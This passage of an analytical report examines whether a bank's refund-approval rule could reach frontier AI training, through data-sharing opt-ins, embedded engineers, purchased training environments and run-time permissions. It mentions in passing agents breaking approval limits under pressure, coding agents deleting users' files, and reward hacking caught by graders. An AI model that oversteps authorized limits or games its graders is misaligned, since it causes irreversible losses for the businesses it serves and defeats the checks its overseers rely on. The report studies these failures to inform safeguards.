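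OpenAI ended this default on March 1, 2023. Under the policy quoted in the forum thread *Data privacy and GPT3 fine-tuning*, it would not train on data submitted through the API unless the customer chose to share it. Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reported that earlier API data could have been used for training, and that OpenAI used fine-tuning uploads only to customize the uploader's own model.

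OpenAI (2023) promised in its November 2023 business terms not to use customers' content to improve its services, with no exception for customers who consented. The 2025 contract includes that exception. Customers had been able to opt in since March 2023, so the new wording probably brought the contract into line with existing policy.

A default that has changed once could change again. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes it considers material, and a customer who keeps using the service accepts them. A signed order form generally protects the customer from changes made after signing. Anthropic also gives 30 days' notice in most cases and doesn't apply changes retroactively. In July 2026 ConductAtlas counted 27 changes to OpenAI's documents within 30 days, so the bank should save a dated copy of the terms when it uploads its files. It should also delete the files once the job finishes,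 since a later policy can't apply to files that OpenAI no longer has.

### OpenAI's opt-in

OpenAI lets the owner of a customer's account turn on three kinds of sharing, for all projects or selected ones. All three are off by default. The details below come from OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, updated in late August 2026.

| What the customer shares | What OpenAI offers in return | Who can't take part |
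|---|---|---|
| Playground feedback, with the conversation up to that point | Nothing | Accounts with zero data retention |
| Evaluation and fine-tuning data | Up to seven free evaluation runs a week, and cheaper use of models from shared reinforcement fine-tuning jobs | Accounts with zero data retention |
| Inputs and outputs | Free daily tokens for some customers | Accounts with zero data retention, and Enterprise customers |

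OpenAI says it will use shared data to identify usage patterns, measure the quality of its models and "inform future evaluation and training of models". It takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. It tells customers not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, and requires them to confirm that they have permission to share the rest. In an older sign-up form, OpenAI said more broadly that sharing data improves the models' general capabilities and safety.

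The two rewards for sharing fine-tuning and evaluation data have lost most of their value because OpenAI has retired o4-mini and its variants and scheduled Evals for shutdown. Customers who still use supervised fine-tuning get no discount for sharing.

As of August, OpenAI still offered free tokens for ordinary traffic. Eligible customers with high usage could get up to 1 million a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, while those in the lowest usage tiers could get up to a quarter of that. Traffic to fine-tuned models didn't qualify. If one of the bank's conversations takes 5,000 tokens, a million tokens cover 200 conversations a day. That saving is useful for a small developer but minor for a bank with thousands of customers a day.

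### Who is likely to share

These conditions tend to exclude the buyers with the strictest rules. A bank or hospital that worries about its data is more likely to have zero data retention, which rules out sharing. Without zero data retention, its lawyers would still have to decide whether a refund policy and its list of known customer tricks are confidential, which they probably are.

A made-up example shows how much this could skew the shared material. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 customers have strict rules about what their assistant may do, and that 2% of them share their data, compared with 20% of the rest. OpenAI would receive data from 2 strict customers and 180 others. Strict customers would be 10% of all customers but only about 1% of those who share. A developer using this material to learn what businesses want would see few approval limits and many requests for speed and helpfulness.

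A cautious buyer can avoid this problem by writing training material specifically to share. The bank could invent a shop with a $75 refund limit, made-up customers and a grader that checks the total paid, then share the exercise from a separate account without zero data retention. The exercise would teach the same behavior as the real files and reveal nothing about the bank's weak points. But the bank would pay to write it, and every other customer, including its competitors, would share the benefit.

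### The refund rule, step by step

Suppose the bank had trained its refund limit through OpenAI's reinforcement service while that was available.

| Step | By default | If the bank switches on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank uploads its requests and grader | OpenAI stores them until the bank deletes them | OpenAI may also use them for its own purposes |
| 2. The grader's scores change the weights | Only the bank's variant changes | The same |
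| 3. The variant talks to customers | OpenAI generally keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse | OpenAI may also use the conversations, if the bank turns on the separate setting for inputs and outputs |
| 4. OpenAI chooses material for its own tests and training | **The rule stops here** | OpenAI may choose the bank's material or ignore it |
| 5. OpenAI carries out a frontier training run | The rule has no part in it | The rule may be one exercise among many |
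| 6. OpenAI releases the shared model | The bank's job has had no effect on it | The model may respect stated limits slightly more often |

The first three steps transfer nothing to the shared model, whether or not the bank consents. OpenAI's promise not to train other models on the variant has no exception for customers who share their data. Step 3 could still pass some of the variant's behavior to the shared model if the bank shares conversations in which the variant hands over large refunds, because those transcripts could be used almost unchanged as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

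At step 4, consent allows OpenAI to use what the customer shares but doesn't require it to. OpenAI's sharing page doesn't mention graders by name, but an evaluation consists of test cases and the graders that score them, so a customer who shares evaluations presumably shares the graders too. OpenAI could then run the bank's test on its next shared model without training the model on it. If the model failed, the developers would know that it ignores refund limits under pressure and could write their own training exercises to correct that.

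The form of the bank's data also affects whether OpenAI could train on it. If the $200 figure appears only in the grader, OpenAI would have to discard or rewrite the requests. If each conversation states the limit, OpenAI could reuse the conversations with other figures. Stating the limit in each conversation therefore makes the bank's own variant easier to update and could also make the data useful for the shared model.

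The bank can withdraw consent at any time by switching sharing off, but a model that has already trained on the material keeps whatever it learned.

If the bank uses Microsoft, its files don't reach OpenAI unless the bank submits them separately. An Anthropic customer can join the Development Partner Program, which allows Anthropic to train on the data the customer submits. If the bank trains an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider sees the rule unless the bank publishes or shares it.

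Evaluations and graders that a developer buys, or that its engineers write at a customer's office, can reach a training run by other routes.

### Permission and practice

Contracts show what a provider may do with the bank's files, not what it did, and the bank has few ways to check.

An independent auditor has assessed OpenAI's security controls, and customers can request the latest report once a year. OpenAI says its SOC 2 audit, a common type of review for companies that hold other firms' data, covers security and confidentiality. Such a review might find that too many employees can copy customers' files, but it doesn't inspect the datasets used in a training run. A clean report is therefore only indirect evidence that OpenAI keeps its no-training promise.

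OpenAI and Anthropic would face different liability for breaking the promise. Both treat customers' content as confidential information and generally limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI lifts that cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate training on protected files. Anthropic's cap has no such exception, although a court or arbitrator might refuse to apply it to deliberate wrongdoing. If the cap held, a bank that had spent $50,000 with Anthropic in those 12 months could recover no more than that. Damage to a provider's reputation would probably deter it more than either clause, since its business with companies depends on the promise.

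By July 2026, no public evidence had contradicted the providers' promises. This is some evidence that the providers keep them, because many employees would know about a breach and one might report it. But OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to settle most disputes by arbitration, which is usually private, and OpenAI bars class actions. A dispute about training data could therefore end without the public learning what the files contained.

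The developers' disclosures are more informative but general. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the sources of the company's training data as public information on the internet, data from partnerships with other organizations, and material that its researchers provide or generate. Data shared by customers isn't on the list, although OpenAI invites customers to opt in to sharing right after it. The list may leave out a small source. OpenAI doesn't say there how many customers share data, how much of it the company uses, or whether any of it changed a model. Its 2022 account of InstructGPT, by contrast, reported how many customer prompts went into each stage of training, and similar figures for a current model would largely answer the question.

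A buyer can run a limited check for whether its files were used to train a shared model. The bank could put an invented detail in its training files, such as a refund code that exists nowhere else, and later ask new shared models to complete it. If a model produced the code, that would be strong evidence that the files had reached the training data, provided the code hadn't leaked some other way. If no model produced it, the bank would learn little, because a developer can train on a few hundred requests without the model memorizing any of them. The check also wouldn't detect whether OpenAI had learned from the bank's test that its model ignores refund limits and then written new exercises of its own, which a cautious buyer might welcome.

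## Company statements and market behavior: indirect routes into frontier training

A customer can influence a shared model even if the provider never trains on the customer's files. For example, if an engineer at the provider sees a bank's assistant pay a $900 refund because someone mentioned a supervisor, the engineer can write a similar training exercise about an invented shop. This doesn't require the bank's transcripts, which the contract protects.

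Developers can learn in this way from joint programs with customers, engineers embedded in customers' firms, vendors of simulated workplaces, and what customers generally ask for. The evidence is strongest for simulated workplaces, because developers pay large sums for them and at least one vendor grades whether the model followed the rules. OpenAI's statements about its joint programs and embedded engineers show that it wants to learn from customers, but they don't link any shared model's behavior to a customer's rule.

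### Joint research programs

OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024 through a research program for organizations with complex tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, participants got early access and could give feedback to improve the service before its public release. OpenAI presented projects that trained a small model, o1-mini, for expert work. Thomson Reuters trained it as a legal assistant, and a researcher at Berkeley Lab trained it to identify the genes that cause a patient's symptoms.

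By the public launch in May 2025, OpenAI was also offering a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets, which could "help improve future OpenAI models", according to *Fine-tuning updates*, a post on its developer forum. VentureBeat reported that training cost $100 an hour. If the discount applied to that fee, a bank whose job ran for ten hours would have saved $500 by sharing its refund requests.

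In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced the Pioneers Program, which had more potential to affect shared models. OpenAI's researchers would help a handful of startups train custom models for their top three uses. They would also design tests of how well models do the work of particular industries, including law, finance and insurance, with several companies from each. OpenAI wanted these tests to "guide model development" and planned to publish them later.

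A buyer's rule could reach every developer through a published test. Suppose a bank contributed 200 cases in which a customer claims an approval that doesn't exist. Any developer could run them on its next model, count how often it makes the payment, and write training exercises to correct the behavior. Developers might train too closely to the test, though, as in Anthropic's experiment with blackmail scenarios.

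OpenAI's announcement describes the tests as a standard for good work and doesn't mention limits on what a model may do. A test of work quality can easily miss a violation of such limits. GDPval, which OpenAI built with professionals averaging 14 years of experience, has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts grade it by choosing between a model's work and a human's, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). An expert comparing two well-written refund letters, for example, couldn't tell whether the model got approval before sending the money.

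### Engineers inside customers' firms

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a business it controls, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. Its founding partners include the banks BBVA and Goldman Sachs. The company sends engineers to work inside customers' firms. They choose a few workflows with the firm's managers, then build systems connecting OpenAI's models to the firm's data, tools and controls. OpenAI expected to gain about 150 engineers and other specialists from Tomoro, a consulting firm it had agreed to buy. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported in July that a second purchase would give the company hundreds of engineers.

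At the bank, such an engineer might set up the refund gateway, write its tests and see every time the model tried to get past the limit. OpenAI would learn far more from this than from a training file. OpenAI says the business will keep customers closely connected to the teams that shape its frontier models, and that it will "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to other organizations.

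But a solution pattern is a way of building a system around a model, and OpenAI doesn't say that the engineers' tests or graders enter training. Much of the information it describes also flows from OpenAI to the engineers, who know which capabilities are coming and build for them. OpenAI's job advertisement *Platform Engineering Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* is more specific about what comes back. The manager helps decide which parts of a customer project "should generalize" and which should remain specific to that customer, and hands the reusable parts to OpenAI's product teams. If five banks needed refund limits, OpenAI would probably add an approval feature to its agent software, which would apply the limits at run time.

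Ownership of the by-products is also unclear, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover it. The bank owns its refund policy and transcripts, and OpenAI's standard contract bars training on them by default. A grader the engineer writes to add up refunds and compare the total with $200 is harder to classify. Under US copyright law, the engineer's employer generally owns it unless a contract assigns it to the client. The engineer also learns that the model gives in when a customer mentions a supervisor. Nobody owns that knowledge, and the engineer takes it to the next project.

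The bank should settle this before the work starts. It could ask to own the tests and graders, which it will need whenever it changes models. If it wants shared models to respect limits like its own, it could also let OpenAI reuse a version of them with the bank's details removed. Under the standard contract, sharing is a setting in the customer's account, but here the bank can negotiate it for each test.

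### What developers buy

Developers also pay outside companies to build training environments. In early 2026, Barber and Denain collected answers for Epoch AI, a research organization, from 18 people at environment startups and AI labs. The two researchers describe each task as an instruction to the model plus a grader, so a vendor that sells tasks also sells judgments about what counts as good work.

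Mathematics and coding came first, and office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records was growing quickly. One founder said that labs favor what is valuable and quantifiable.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
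| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas to train its ChatGPT agent. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors, while OpenAI uses fewer but spends more on data overall. In 2025 Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, according to a report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite.

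At these prices, a developer could easily afford to train general respect for refund limits. A replica of a payment system for $300,000 and 500 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $400,000 to $1.3 million in total, at most 0.13 percent of $1 billion. Computing would add about $1.2 million, based on an estimate of $2,400 per task from Mechanize, a company that makes training environments. Developers also reuse the website replicas they buy, which would spread the cost over several models.

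Companies can now also sell their operational data for AI training. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that micro1, an AI training company, plans to spend $1 billion over 12 months on this data, including standard operating procedures and records of how teams make decisions, and turn it into training environments. Its lowest payment level starts above $100,000 and its highest above $1 million, far more than the $500 the bank might have saved by sharing its data with OpenAI.

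The bank's refund procedure is the kind of document micro1 asks for. The company's *Enterprise Data Partnership* page invites financial services firms to apply but asks for 30 to 200 employees, so a large bank may not qualify. micro1 promises to remove confidential information and delete the original files after processing, and the seller keeps ownership of the data. Removing the bank's name and changing the limit from $200 to $75 would not harm an exercise about respecting limits. But the seller doesn't write the grader, so a developer could set a task in the bank's simulated office and reward the model only for settling complaints quickly.

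A failed company's rules can also end up in this market. When Spirit Airlines went bankrupt, Google bid $10 million for decades of its documents, emails and data, and Google's lawyers told a court-appointed privacy official that Google would use the de-identified data to train AI models. Shao (2026) reports in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* that micro1 offered $12.5 million. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds, and the pilots' union argued that some safety records should stay confidential even without names. The court had not approved a sale by September 14, 2026.

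### Rules among the graded behaviors

Plato, a startup founded in 2025, builds replicas of customer support, finance and other office jobs that AI labs use to train and test agents. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company checks whether the agent followed the rules as well as whether it reached the right result. This is the clearest sign that AI labs buy training in workplace rules, although the article doesn't name the labs or the rules.

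Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, tests something closer to a scope limit. In one of its tasks, an agent edits a contract while the deal changes, using 160 files, 21 emails and four meeting notes. It has to make the latest changes without altering the provisions that should stay the same. Shao (2026) reports in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that the best of seven frontier models averaged 51% on the benchmark's 88 tasks, which simulate the checks made before a company is bought. Halluminate builds environments aimed at the weaknesses it finds, and its chief executive says four of the top five closed-source US labs are paying customers.

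Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, with support tickets, email and Slack threads. Its investors include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Their investments suggest that some insiders expect demand for realistic workplace simulations, but give little indication of which behaviors the graders reward.

Barber and Denain's interviewees did not list approval rules among their criteria for quality. Their main concern was reward hacking. That concern may still help a cautious buyer indirectly, because a vendor that wants to catch cheating has to look at how the agent got its result. Plato gives this as its reason for checking the rules. But a grader built to catch cheating would pass an honest $350 refund that nobody had approved, unless someone wrote the approval limit into the task.

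The interviewees' views on difficulty are a bigger obstacle. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time and moving on to harder ones. A simple refund exercise that the model gets right 98% of the time would already have been dropped, although the bank cares about the remaining 2%.

A developer could put the limit inside a harder job, but the training signal would still be weak. Suppose the model finishes the job in 30% of its attempts and independently breaks the limit in 2%. Then 0.6% of attempts would finish the job but break the limit, and a grader that didn't check the limit would wrongly reward them. A group of 64 attempts has about a 32% chance (1 − 0.994⁶⁴) of including at least one. In the other two-thirds of groups, adding the limit to the grader would change nothing.

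Developers can also train scope limits without buying anything from a vendor. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes a user had made. So while training GPT-5.3-Codex, it had a simulated user make conflicting edits as the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. This is better evidence than any vendor's funding announcement because OpenAI itself states, in the model's safety documentation, what it rewarded during reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not attribute this training to a buyer's request.

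Purchases of training environments give an incomplete picture of what developers train on. Developers build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and vendors often don't know how customers use what they sell. Official disclosures don't provide the missing detail. In its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content for the EU's AI Act, OpenAI names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the others by broad categories such as reference materials and source code. These categories are too general to show whether the training included a refund exercise.

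### Demand for control

Customers may also have influenced shared models by showing what they wanted. OpenAI said early users of reinforcement fine-tuning mainly used it to turn instructions into working code, extract facts into a fixed format, and apply complex rules correctly. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was winding down the fine-tuning platform, one reason it gave was that its newer shared models followed instructions better. The overlap suggests that OpenAI put into the shared model some of what customers had been paying to train separately.

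OpenAI doesn't say that customers' requests led it to make its models more obedient, and it had other reasons to do so. It sells coding agents that can delete a user's work, and it has its own safety requirements. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits changes at several stages, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Astra's clean record on the refund tasks in Sadon and colleagues' benchmark agrees with this. The improvement is therefore well supported, but the part customers' requests played in it is a guess.

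Whatever the cause, buyers now get a shared model that follows limits better, and they supply the limits at run time. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default and can edit only the files in the current project. Users can expand these permissions and approve commands that run with full access, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Whether buyers' rules restrict the developer

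When customers set limits at run time, their caution may not make developers' own systems more cautious. If a developer trains its shared model on thousands of exercises in which a business states a limit and the grader rewards keeping it, the model learns to keep whatever limit its deployer sets. When the developer uses the same model as an agent on its own servers, the developer is the deployer and can choose not to set any limits.

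The exercises could even teach the model to treat the absence of a stated limit as permission. If every simulated business had a refund limit, the model might escalate refunds that a business without a limit wanted it to pay. A careful developer would include some businesses with no limit and reward the model for paying their refunds. The better the training works for customers, the more closely the model's caution follows its deployer's instructions.

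However, a model may acquire habits that apply when nobody has stated a rule. Most instructions are incomplete, and engineers at AI companies are as likely as anyone else to give incomplete ones. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex gives the example of "clean the folder", a request that can lead an agent to delete files the user needed.

| Instruction to an agent on the developer's servers | Effect of the conditional rule | Effect of a habit of asking first |
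|---|---|---|
| "Delete only the files in the test folder" | The agent leaves other files alone | Little change |
| "Clean the folder" | None, because nobody set a limit | The agent asks before it deletes anything it can't restore |
| "Delete whatever you like and don't ask" | None | Probably none, because the deployer has lifted the limit |

The habit of asking first matters in the middle row, which may be common. Suppose the developer's agents reach 1,000 irreversible steps a month and their instructions cover 900. A perfectly obedient model follows the instructions in those 900 cases. If it also asks first in 70 of the other 100, then 30 steps go ahead without anyone having considered them, instead of 100.

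OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving the user's edits alone, seemingly whether or not the user asked for it, which shows that a developer can train such a habit directly. OpenAI also added instructions to its Codex software for the same purpose, so it apparently didn't rely on the habit alone. It tells developers that its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, "excels at exercising care", which describes the model's default behavior rather than its response to a particular customer's rule.

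It is less certain whether a habit learned from buyers' rules would carry over. Caution often spreads further than its trainers intend, as it did in Fazlija and colleagues' models. Anthropic's training on ethical advice also carried over to very different situations, but OpenAI's training on documents about well-behaved AI had little effect in realistic tests. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove excess caution, because customers dislike agents that keep asking.

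The effect probably depends on how the exercises are designed. If the developer rewards finishing the job whenever the prompt contains no limit, training removes the habit. If some exercises leave the limit out by mistake, as real instructions do, and reward the model for asking, training strengthens the habit. A cautious buyer who wants to influence shared models would therefore do well to submit cases in which someone forgot to state the limit.

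Even a strong habit in a model protects the developer mainly against its own carelessness, because a developer that wants an agent to act without asking can say so in the prompt or retrain the model, as Amazon did to make Nova refuse less. Buyers don't have the weights and have no say in how the developer uses them internally.

Developers sometimes restrict themselves for other reasons. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI restarted a large frontier reinforcement learning run that it had paused in connection with new safety and security requirements, but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI set these requirements itself, and they applied to training, which customers' instructions do not affect.
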